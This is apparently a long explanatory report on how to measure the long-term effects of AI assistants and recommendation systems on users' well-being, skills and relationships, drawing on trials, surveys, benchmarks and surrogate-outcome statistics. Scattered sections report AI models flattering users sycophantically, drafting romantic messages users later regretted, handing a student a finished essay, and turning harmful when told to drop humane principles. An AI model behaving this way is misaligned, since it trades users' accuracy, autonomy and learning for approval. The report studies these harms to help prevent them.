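Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. They also reported feeling more competent and autonomous, though the groups had not differed on either measure at the end of the abstinence period. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some effects take longer to appear. The follow-up does not cleanly separate lasting effects from those of continued abstinence, because the 14-day group said they were still using AI less. However, the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

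### Approval of conversations that may weaken autonomy

Experiments have to create situations in which an assistant might lead people astray, but company records show how users rate such conversations when they arise naturally. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for the risk that the assistant would distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

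Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, chose the emojis and advised them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those flagged for each of the three kinds of risk had above-average thumbs-up rates. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the riskier response, so it did not reliably discourage such responses either.

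The flagged conversations had the potential for harm, but most of the records do not show whether harm occurred. A shy person who gets a date with the help of a scripted message may have good reason to press thumbs-up. Users who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't. Still, a thumbs-up given during the conversation cannot reflect the regret a user might feel a week later on realizing that the messages did not sound like them.

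Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how approval relates to reliability by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

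The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.66 for respect, and the most sycophantic version scored 4.47. For satisfaction, the accurate version scored 3.76, and the default scored 4.41. A second group of 198 people used the AI for feedback on emails they had written. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

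These results do not prove that people prefer to hear falsehoods. Accuracy and approval were measured in different tasks, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone. Users also rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people liked the strongest friendliness setting less than the moderate one. Ratings may therefore put some limit on flattery and false intimacy, though they did not prevent the ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025.

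When people can compare styles directly, many still choose the agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they most wanted to keep using. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### From weeks to years of friendship

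None of these experiments followed a friendship long enough to see whether it survived. The closest thing to long-term evidence is a survey of users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged with the chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

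The survey cannot establish whether chatbot use or low in-person contact came first. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had little company. Those who returned for the second survey had also started with lower well-being than those who did not. When the analysis controlled for initial well-being and later chatbot use, initial use had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

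Even if these associations were entirely causal, the estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through reduced time with others would be small. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. One standard deviation more in-person contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

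In several other studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, AI companions reduced loneliness or made people feel heard. The two sets of findings do not necessarily conflict, because a companion could relieve loneliness tonight and still reduce contact with people over a year. Someone with no one to call may also have little human contact to lose.

Small effects over a few weeks could grow or fade over a decade. Someone who asks friends for less help may hear from them less, and so have fewer people to ask. The widening difference in social contact during Zhao's trial is consistent with that, as is the larger fall in loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. But people who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which is hard to reconcile with a simple build-up of harm. People may also adjust, as Kirk's participants did when the appeal of a friendly AI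 wore off. Nobody has yet measured whether assistants make people lose friends, so claiming that they will means extrapolating from loneliness scores and two weeks of socializing.

Zhang and colleagues point out that when people give their time and attention to an AI, their friends and families lose company and support too. All of these studies surveyed only the users. If a user was content but had stopped calling a friend, the studies would not have measured the friend's loss.

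## Choosing measures of long-term success

Most of the trials described so far measured their outcomes within days or weeks of the AI use. To know whether its product serves a good that takes years to achieve, a company needs a measure that will still make sense years later, but few companies collect one. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* points out that measures of well-being cost more and are less standardized than measures of engagement, so they have less influence on what companies build.

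### Skills and projects

The most direct measure of a skill is a delayed test of unaided performance. The learner would hold a ten-minute conversation and write an email in Portuguese without the assistant, some weeks after her last practice session and then once a year. The delay matters because a test on the same evening would partly measure what is still fresh in her mind.

Such tests can mislead. People do better the second time they see the same questions, so the tester needs different versions of equal difficulty. A grammar quiz would not show whether she can follow several Brazilians talking at once. Tests at home also need supervision, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after the researchers had told them not to.

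For a project, whether the person finished by a date they chose at the start is an obvious but imperfect measure of success. A finished manuscript may be mostly the assistant's work, and someone who abandons a book may have good reasons. This measure also gives the same score to someone who wrote nine chapters out of ten and someone who wrote none.

Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman devised in 1968 to evaluate mental health services, gives credit for partial success. Before the work starts, the person and an interviewer describe five possible results and number them from −2 to +2, with 0 for the result they expect. For the man writing a history of his town, 0 might be a full draft within two years, −2 no progress at all, and +2 a published book. Someone else later decides which description best fits the actual result. Researchers can then average the scores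 of people with different projects.

If success is measured by whether people reach their goals, easy goals produce high scores. An assistant that talked people into modest goals would look successful, so researchers should record people's goals before randomly assigning the assistant.

### Relationships and decisions

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026) used a common three-question loneliness scale. Respondents rate how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total between 3 and 9. The scale is short enough to repeat every few weeks. But it measures how lonely people feel, and a chatbot could make a user feel less lonely while their friendships lapse.

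Network scales count a person's social ties. On the Lubben Social Network Scale, developed for older adults, respondents say how many relatives and friends they hear from at least once a month, and how many they could call on for help. A high count does not show closeness, because a person can hear from twenty people in a group chat and confide in none of them. Counts also stay the same when new friends replace old ones. To measure whether friendships last, researchers could ask users to name five friends at the start of a study, then ask each year whether they are still in touch and still help each other. Asking the friends the same questions would reveal losses that users do not notice or mention.

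Engagement data cannot replace these questions. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) examines which signs in an eight-question test for internet addiction a platform could detect from its own records. Only two were likely to be detectable: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly failing to cut down. A platform would usually have no record that a user had put a relationship or a job at risk through internet use.

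To assess a decision, a researcher can later ask the user whether they regret it. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, covering regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals. The Decision Regret Scale, which comes from medicine, has five statements, including "I regret the choice that was made." Statements like this could identify users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later felt the words were not their own.

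Regret depends partly on luck, since a sensible career move can end in redundancy. People also tend to justify choices they can no longer reverse, and they cannot regret an option they never knew about, such as the lessons the learner's feed never showed her. A major decision needs more than one follow-up because regret can fade or grow over the years.

### A life as a whole

Three questionnaires are commonly used to measure how a person's whole life is going. The last one in the table is by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, and *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of its wording.

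| Questionnaire | Content | Sample wording | Main weakness for judging a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Five statements about life overall, each rated 1–7 | "I am satisfied with my life" | Does not show which good changed |
| PERMA-Profiler | 23 questions on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment, health and negative feelings, each rated 0–10 | How often people become absorbed in what they are doing | An absorbing feed could raise the engagement score |
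| VanderWeele's flourishing questions | Two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships, with two more on money in the longer version, each rated 0–10 | "being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later" | Two questions per area give only a rough score |

Researchers can use any of these measures once or twice a year. All of them respond far more to illness, divorce and money troubles than to an app, so any one product will usually have a small effect on them. Anderson and colleagues give them a suitable role, which is to evaluate a whole study together with outcomes specific to the decision or habit in question. If the learner's Portuguese improved but her life satisfaction fell, the company would want to know what else it had changed.

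### Why answers change when the good does not

When people's lives improve, their mood or satisfaction rises and then tends to drift back towards its earlier level, though not always all the way. The learner might rate her life 8 out of 10 in the month of her first real conversation in Recife and 7 a year later, when she speaks even better. A hedonist could accept the lower rating if her feelings really have faded, but on an objective list theory she has lost nothing. A survey in the first month would also exaggerate how much happier fluency will make her over the years.

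Standards also change. After three months she might rate her Portuguese 6 out of 10, and after two years only 5, because she now compares herself with Brazilians rather than with her evening class. This can reverse the result of a trial, since a product that teaches well may raise its users' standards and so lower their ratings, while one that flatters them may do the opposite. Researchers can measure how her standards have changed by having her rate the same recording of another learner each time, or avoid the problem by using a test that someone else marks.

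Passing moods may also affect judgments of life as a whole. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people who answered the phone on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people who answered on rainy ones. But in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found almost no effect of weather in answers from more than a million Americans. Random moods matter little in a large trial anyway, since they affect both groups alike. A survey that appears in the app just after a pleasant session could bias the results, because the product itself has influenced the user's mood. Emailing the survey at a random time of day would avoid that.

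People who have stopped using a product are the hardest to survey, and leaving them out can make the product appear to change well-being when it hasn't. Suppose a company tests two versions of a feed on 1,000 people each. In both groups, half rate their lives 8 and half rate them 6, and neither version changes anyone's rating. The old version keeps everyone, while the new one drives away 400 of the less satisfied people. A survey of current users gives an average of 7 for the old version and about 7.7 for the new one. To avoid this error, the company has to contact everyone it assigned to either version, including people who deleted the app, and probably has to pay them to answer.

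### Six weeks with the Flourish app

The trial by Cachia and colleagues shows what researchers can learn by measuring repeatedly. It tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least two days a week or to go without it. The students filled in surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks, though some measures were included only in the first and last.

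| Average score | No app, start | No app, week 6 | App, start | App, week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0–36) | 18.48 | 17.21 | 18.93 | 19.38 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.60 | 5.40 | 5.58 | 5.10 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | 5.61 | 5.68 | 5.64 | 6.11 |
| Flourishing Scale (8–56) | 44.97 | 44.34 | 44.59 | 44.92 |

The comparison group changes how to interpret these numbers. Positive feelings hardly rose among students with the app, but they fell among the others as the term went on. Surveying only app users would have missed that difference. Loneliness fell by 0.48 points among app users, but it also fell by 0.20 points among students without any app, so surveying only users would have overstated the app's effect.

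By week 6 the app group was 0.33 standard deviations ahead on positive feelings, although about a fifth of that gap existed at the start. The gap had grown since week 4, so there was no sign of adaptation yet. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress and students' confidence in their academic ability did not change detectably.

The evidence for a benefit is modest. Six of the eight main measures passed the usual 5% threshold for a difference that develops over time, but none would remain significant under a strict correction for testing eight measures. The students knew whether they had the app, and those without it got nothing in its place, so expectations may explain some of the effect. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

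About 28% of the students did not complete the last survey. Completion rates were similar in the two groups, at 74% and 70%, which is reassuring, but different sorts of people may have dropped out of each. If the missing app users felt half a standard deviation worse than those who answered, while the missing students in the other group were typical of their group, the lead in positive feelings would shrink from 0.33 to about 0.19. The trial also ended at week 6, so it cannot show whether the students who felt they belonged in November had more friends by graduation.

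### How many people a trial needs

Long-term effects of a single product are often small, and small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or "power", of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.2, n is 15.68 / 0.04, or about 390. For an effect of 0.05, it is 15.68 / 0.0025, or about 6,300. An effect a quarter of the size therefore takes sixteen times as many people.

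Because some people will drop out, a company has to recruit more than n people. It can find the number by dividing n by the share it expects to answer the final survey. The table uses 72%, the share who completed the last Flourish survey, and 40%, a guess for a trial that lasts several years.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Everyone answers | 72% answer | 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 540 | 980 |
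| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,180 | 3,920 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 8,710 | 15,680 |

Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision but not for bias. If unhappy users are the ones who stop answering, a trial with 15,680 people per group will produce a precise but biased estimate.

Low use increases the number of people a trial needs more than dropout does. If only half the people who receive a new feature use it, and the others gain nothing, the average effect falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the trial needs four times as many people. In the Flourish trial, 43% of the students with the app met the recommended minimum level of use in every period. Adjusting for scores measured at the start cuts the required number by about half if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with scores at the end.

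By this formula, a single survey of the roughly 175 students per group who finished the Flourish trial could detect an effect of about 0.3. Repeated surveys could detect somewhat smaller effects. The trial found no detectable change in depression or academic confidence, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Even an effect of 0.05 on loneliness could matter across a hundred million people. Large platforms have enough users to detect effects much smaller than 0.3, but they usually lack the survey responses.

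### Benchmarks that grade the text

A cheaper approach is to grade what a model writes. For the Flourishing AI Benchmark, Hilliard and colleagues gave 28 models 1,229 questions covering the six areas in VanderWeele's longer questionnaire, plus faith. Other models, acting as experts, graded the free-text answers. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at the time, 72 out of 100. More than three-quarters of the questions had a known correct answer, and many of these came from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. A model can therefore raise its Health score by learning more anatomy, whether or not any user becomes healthier.

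HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests how models behave under pressure. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, it gave 15 models 800 prompts on topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Many models did better when told to put humane principles first, but most became harmful when told to disregard them.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), combines 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including versions of the two above. One model plays a teenager or an adult who puts pressure on the model under test over six turns, and another judges the conversation. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development,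 where the corresponding figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a student for ideas and ended by supplying a whole essay, "ready to paste in".

Developers can get this useful information before release. In the experiment on fractions, the harm was concentrated among people who took answers, so a model that readily provides finished work is a reason for concern. But MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cautions that the scores do not directly measure effects on users, and that a model can pass a test of supporting agency without its users becoming more autonomous. The judge is also imperfect. It matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, and the experts agreed little with one another on some criteria.

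In trials of AI tutors, well-designed responses have not always led to better results. Khanmigo, the tutor in the Tennessee schools, was built to ask guiding questions, which would score well on a benchmark of this kind, but most students hardly used it. The protective version of GPT-4 in the trial by Bastani and colleagues would probably also have scored well, yet it produced no lasting gain in students' unaided performance. Developers can use a benchmark to identify undesirable behavior in a model, but they can find out whether people benefited only by following up with them.

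### Whose idea of a good life

Docherty and Biega object to treating well-being as a technical quantity. They argue that any measure of it contains a judgment about how people should live, and that a company that builds one into a global product imposes that judgment on people who may not share it. Questionnaires about personal satisfaction fit an individualist, largely Western outlook, while other traditions give more weight to duty and social harmony. If the learner gives up Portuguese to look after a parent, her satisfaction score may fall even though she has done what she thinks a good daughter should. They add that low scores often reflect poor housing, low pay or discrimination, and that focusing on each user's habits makes these problems look like personal failings.

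Gloo, the company that led work on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, made faith its seventh area, although VanderWeele regards religious community as one route to flourishing and not as a main component of it. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one low area lowers it sharply. The model o3 scored 43 on faith and 72 overall, and without faith its total would have been about 78. Gloo then produced a second version that kept the same questions but graded answers by explicitly Christian standards. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores for 20 models fell by about 17 points overall and 31 points on faith.

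The usual reply is that a company still makes this choice when it keeps engagement as its measure. Docherty and Biega themselves accept this, saying that designs built only around engagement also promote a particular account of well-being. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that the engagement and retention targets used in training already shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits the results.

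The reply refutes the claim that engagement is a neutral measure, but it does not establish which measure should replace it or that the company should choose. Scoring people against goals they set themselves seems the least intrusive option, and it fits Docherty and Biega's suggestion that users help define what "well" means for them. Even that is not neutral, because it prioritizes individual autonomy, which Skytland and colleagues list as a feature of the secular outlook they criticize. A company can at least publish what it counts as success, so that users can see what they disagree with.

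### Measures for the language learner

Suppose the company behind the learner's feed wants to test a ranking that shows more lessons to people who say they want to speak Portuguese within three years. It could combine these measures:

| Measure | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute conversation and a short email, without AI, marked by people who do not know which ranking the learner had | Start, 6 months, 1 year, 3 years | Main outcome |
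| Her own goal, on a scale from −2 to +2 that she and an interviewer write at the start | 1 and 3 years | Whether she got what she wanted from the language |
| Whether she still wants to learn, and if not, why | At every test | To separate a change of mind from a failure |
| Enjoyment of her evenings, from a week of experience sampling | Start, 6 months, 3 years | What the lessons cost her in the meantime |
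| The three loneliness questions and the Satisfaction with Life Scale | Once a year | Warning of harm elsewhere |

The company should name the conversation and email as the main outcome before the trial starts. Otherwise, it could pick whichever result looked good from five sets of measures and several dates. Beginners all score near the bottom of a language test, so adjusting for their first scores will do little to reduce the number of learners needed. The company should recruit about 980 learners for each ranking to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if 40% still answer after three years.

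Learners who give up Portuguese must stay in the main comparison, even though they no longer want the skill being tested, because the old ranking may have discouraged them. Comparing only people who kept going would hide that effect. The company can report the results with and without those who gave up, and read the reasons they gave. A learner who stopped to look after her father would have the same test score as one who decided, after three years of watching comedy, that she had no gift for languages, but only the second gives the company a reason to suspect its feed.

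## Predicting slow outcomes from quick signals

A company that revises its ranking every few weeks cannot wait three years to learn how each revision affects people's Portuguese. It has to judge most changes by surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements used in place of a later result. If the company once ran a long trial in which it logged learners' practice for the first six weeks and tested their Portuguese three years later, it can use those records to forecast a new change's three-year effect from six weeks of data. The forecast is valid only under assumptions that are easily violated.

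### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method that needs two sets of data. One comes from a short experiment, in which some people get a change and others do not, and nobody's late outcome is known yet. The other consists of past records that contain the same early measures along with the late outcome. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Use the past records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from facts known beforehand, such as a learner's starting level.
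2. Apply the model to everyone in the new experiment. Each person's predicted late outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the people without the change from the average index of the people with it.

In symbols, the index is E[Y | S, X], the expected late outcome Y given the early measures S and the prior facts X. If the model is linear, the forecast reduces to

forecast effect = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

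where each γ is the difference in the late outcome that goes with one extra unit of that measure in the past records, when the other measures stay the same.

The forecast is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, W indicates whether a person got the change, and P indicates whether they belong to the experiment (E) or the past records. Y(1) and Y(0) are the late outcomes a person would have with and without the change, and S(1) and S(0) are defined the same way. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

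| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X and P = E | Among people with the same prior facts, who got the change has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S, X and P = E | For people with the same early measures and prior facts, the change makes no further difference to the late outcome |
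| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same early measures and prior facts lead to the same late outcomes in both sets of data |

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. Researchers had randomly assigned people to it in the late 1980s and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and forecast them with a model fitted to 13,725 people at three other sites. In Riverside, the programme actually raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

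| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was largest early on and then faded, so projecting the first 18 months forward would have given an estimate nearly twice the real effect. The index's estimate was close to the real effect after 18 months but far too low after three months.

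This was a fairly easy test, because early employment is part of the nine-year average and people who have jobs tend to keep them. The link between practice sessions and fluency is looser. The estimate also depended heavily on its assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, they could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points from the 18 months of data, which leaves open whether the programme helped.

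### When practice goes up and Portuguese gets worse

Suppose, in past data, learners who did one extra practice session a week scored 2 points higher on a Portuguese test three years later. A new feature raises practice by 1.5 sessions a week, so the forecast is a gain of 2 × 1.5 = 3 points. But the feature also supplies answers during the exercises, and doing less of the work themselves lowers learners' scores by 5 points. The true effect is 3 − 5 = −2 points. Surrogacy fails because two learners who practise equally often now differ by 5 points if only one has the feature.

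A treatment can improve an early measure that is associated with a better outcome and still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug raised the risk of cardiac death.

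*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the early measure must go with better outcomes, the change must not lower the early measure, and among people with the same early measure, those who got the change must have outcomes at least as good as those who didn't. The answer-giving feature violates only the third condition.

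A designer can look for trouble before collecting any data. VanderWeele, who wrote the flourishing questions, also proposed three things to ask, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. For the new feature they would be:

- Could it harm people's Portuguese by a route that the practice count does not pick up? Here it does, through the answers.
- Could practice and test scores go together because of something else? Keen learners may practise more and also have Brazilian friends, in which case an extra session is worth less than 2 points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such common causes makes forecasts too high.
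- Could it raise practice mainly among people who gain little from practising, such as those who are already fluent?

Whether the assumptions hold is a matter of judgment, because the two data sets behind the forecast cannot settle it. Neither set records both the new feature and a late outcome for the same person, so Athey and colleagues show that the assumptions could be false without any sign of it in the data.

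Researchers with a completed long trial can test surrogacy directly by predicting the late score from the early measures and a term for whether the learner had the feature. If surrogacy holds, that term should be about zero, but in this example it would be −5. In the GAIN data, it was 5.2 points with three months of early measures and only 0.4 with 18 months. A similar test of comparability, with a term for the site, found a small but statistically clear discrepancy of 1.1 points at 18 months, even though the forecast was good.

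A quicker safeguard is to add an early measure that the harm would affect, such as a short quiz at six weeks, taken without the assistant. Suppose the model fitted to past data now gives 1 point for each extra weekly session and 1.5 for each point on the quiz. The feature adds 1.5 sessions but lowers quiz scores by 2 points, so the forecast becomes 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. This forecast is slightly off, but the company would no longer launch the feature by mistake. Athey and colleagues make the same point with clickbait. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but people click on misleading advertisements without being interested in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a measure reveals some of the difference.

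A surrogate that passes these tests for one change may still fail for the next. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes that validation generally relies on completed studies, so *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes ways to estimate how well a surrogate would hold up in a new one. An average can also conceal harm to individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews, among other work, a method for bounding the share of people whose early measures look good while their real outcome gets worse.

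### How often early results point the wrong way

People who run experiments professionally worry less about reversals than statisticians do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

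The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook weakened the quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
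| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was above the holdout after three months |

In nearly all these cases, both the early and the late measure were forms of engagement. Netflix use after two weeks predicts use after two months, which is reassuring for the company but gives little evidence about whether practice sessions predict fluency. The same caution applies to *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), in which a surrogate index soon gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

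Workshop participants said that the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome that matters, is often hard to beat. For the learner, that would be an unaided conversation test at six weeks, which is much closer to fluency than any count of sessions. Such a surrogate may still overstate the long-term effect. In GAIN, estimates based on early employment had the right direction but were nearly twice the right size.

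Participants also preferred to learn the link between early and late measures from past experiments, because in ordinary usage data other factors can affect both. For example, people with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, whatever the company does. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in its index, and few have enough. Also, if one group in an experiment happens to contain keener users, its early and late figures will both look better, so even experiments on changes that had no effect will seem to show a strong link. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

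A quick signal can also stop predicting a slow outcome because a company acts on the prediction. In one participant's example, a platform finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 activity, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before.

### Spotify's two-month outcome

Spotify ranks some podcasts by an outcome that takes two months to observe. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, start from the observation that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Their score for a show the user has never heard is

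score = (chance of a listen if recommended) × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

where the later days fall within about 60 days of the first listen. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying show A and would return on one day, but a 6% chance of trying show B and would return on five. Show A scores 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and show B scores 0.06 × 6 = 0.36, so B ranks higher although A would get more clicks. Maystre and colleagues chose 60 days as long enough for a listening habit to appear and short enough to measure in an experiment.

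The formula comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a decision is valued by all the reward that follows it. In principle, Spotify could have credited each recommendation with everything the user did on the app over the next two months, but it is hard to tell how much any one recommendation contributed to that total, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

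They made the problem manageable by counting only later listening to the recommended show. They also assumed that people who discover a show through a recommendation later listen to it as much as similar people who find it by searching. This surrogacy assumption let them learn from discoveries anywhere on the app. It held up well in a live test, where the forecasts closely matched what listeners did.

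That test gave each user one recommendation on the home screen. Among users for whom the competing methods picked different shows, the new score led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days. In a larger test, Spotify changed the order of a single row of podcasts for nine weeks. Total podcast listening was 1.7% higher in the eighth week, a gain that had built up over weeks.

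### Learning about a new show before the two months are over

Nobody can yet measure a 60-day listening outcome for a show that came out last week. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value only by trying them. Its solution relies on the final result becoming easier to predict each day.

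The algorithm keeps a forecast for every show, with a margin of uncertainty, and a Bayesian filter revises both as data arrive. The starting forecast comes from older shows, whose complete records reveal how early listening relates to the full two months. With only one early measure, the revision would be

new forecast = old forecast + K × (observed early listening − expected early listening)

K = C / (σ² + v/n)

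Here C is the covariance, across older shows, between average early listening and average two-month listening. σ² is how much average early listening varies from show to show, v is how much listeners to the same show differ, and n is the number of listeners so far.

Suppose people typically return to a new show on 1.5 days in the first week and 6 days over two months, and that C/σ² is 4. One new show's first listeners return on 2.5 days in the first week, one more than expected. If there are thousands of them, v/n is close to zero and the forecast rises by 4, to 10 days. If there are so few that v/n equals σ², K is 2 and the forecast rises by 2, to 8 days. The real filter applies the same method to a separate yes-or-no record for each day, and its forecasts for Spotify's podcasts were fairly accurate after only 10 days of data.

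The algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose what to recommend. It draws one plausible value for each show from the show's current forecast, then recommends the show with the highest value. As a result, it sometimes recommends shows whose forecasts are uncertain but soon stops recommending those with clearly poor records.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, compared the filter with two alternatives in simulations based on Spotify data. One alternative judged shows by whether people came back the next day, and the other waited the full 60 days. When new shows kept arriving, compared with always picking the best show, the filter lost less than half as much listening as either alternative did.

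Spotify then tested the filter on hundreds of millions of users for two months. The comparison group already had the 60-day score, so the test isolated the benefit of learning sooner. For recently released shows, each displayed recommendation led to over 50% more listening minutes in the following 60 days. Across all shows the gain was over 10%, though there were slightly fewer first listens. The live version ranked shows by their forecasts, without the random draws, so the gains came from the filter.

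These are large gains, but two months of repeated listening is still a measure of engagement. It improves on clicks because it excludes shows that people try and drop, but it cannot distinguish a podcast that teaches the learner Portuguese from one she plays in the background while she cooks. A ten-lesson course she finishes and never needs again would score below a comedy show she plays on forty evenings. The same filter could in principle forecast a test score if someone organized the tests.

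### Health apps that count the cost of a message

Designers of health apps have worked on a related problem, in which a message that helps now may make the next one easier to ignore. They distinguish a proximal outcome, which a message should change within minutes or hours, from a distal outcome, such as fitness or healthy teeth months later. Many of these apps use the phone's sensors or the user's reports of stress, craving or mood to decide when to send a message.

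Researchers test which app messages work through micro-randomized trials, which randomize each person repeatedly, at every moment when the app could send a message. In a trial of the walking app HeartSteps, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) followed 44 adults for six weeks, with up to five such moments a day. An activity suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, just short of statistical significance. The effect was much stronger at the start and faded over the following weeks.

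Such a trial needs few people because each person provides many comparisons. But everyone gets messages at some times and not at others, so the trial cannot show whether the messages made anyone fitter after a year. Testing that requires an ordinary trial in which some people never have the app.

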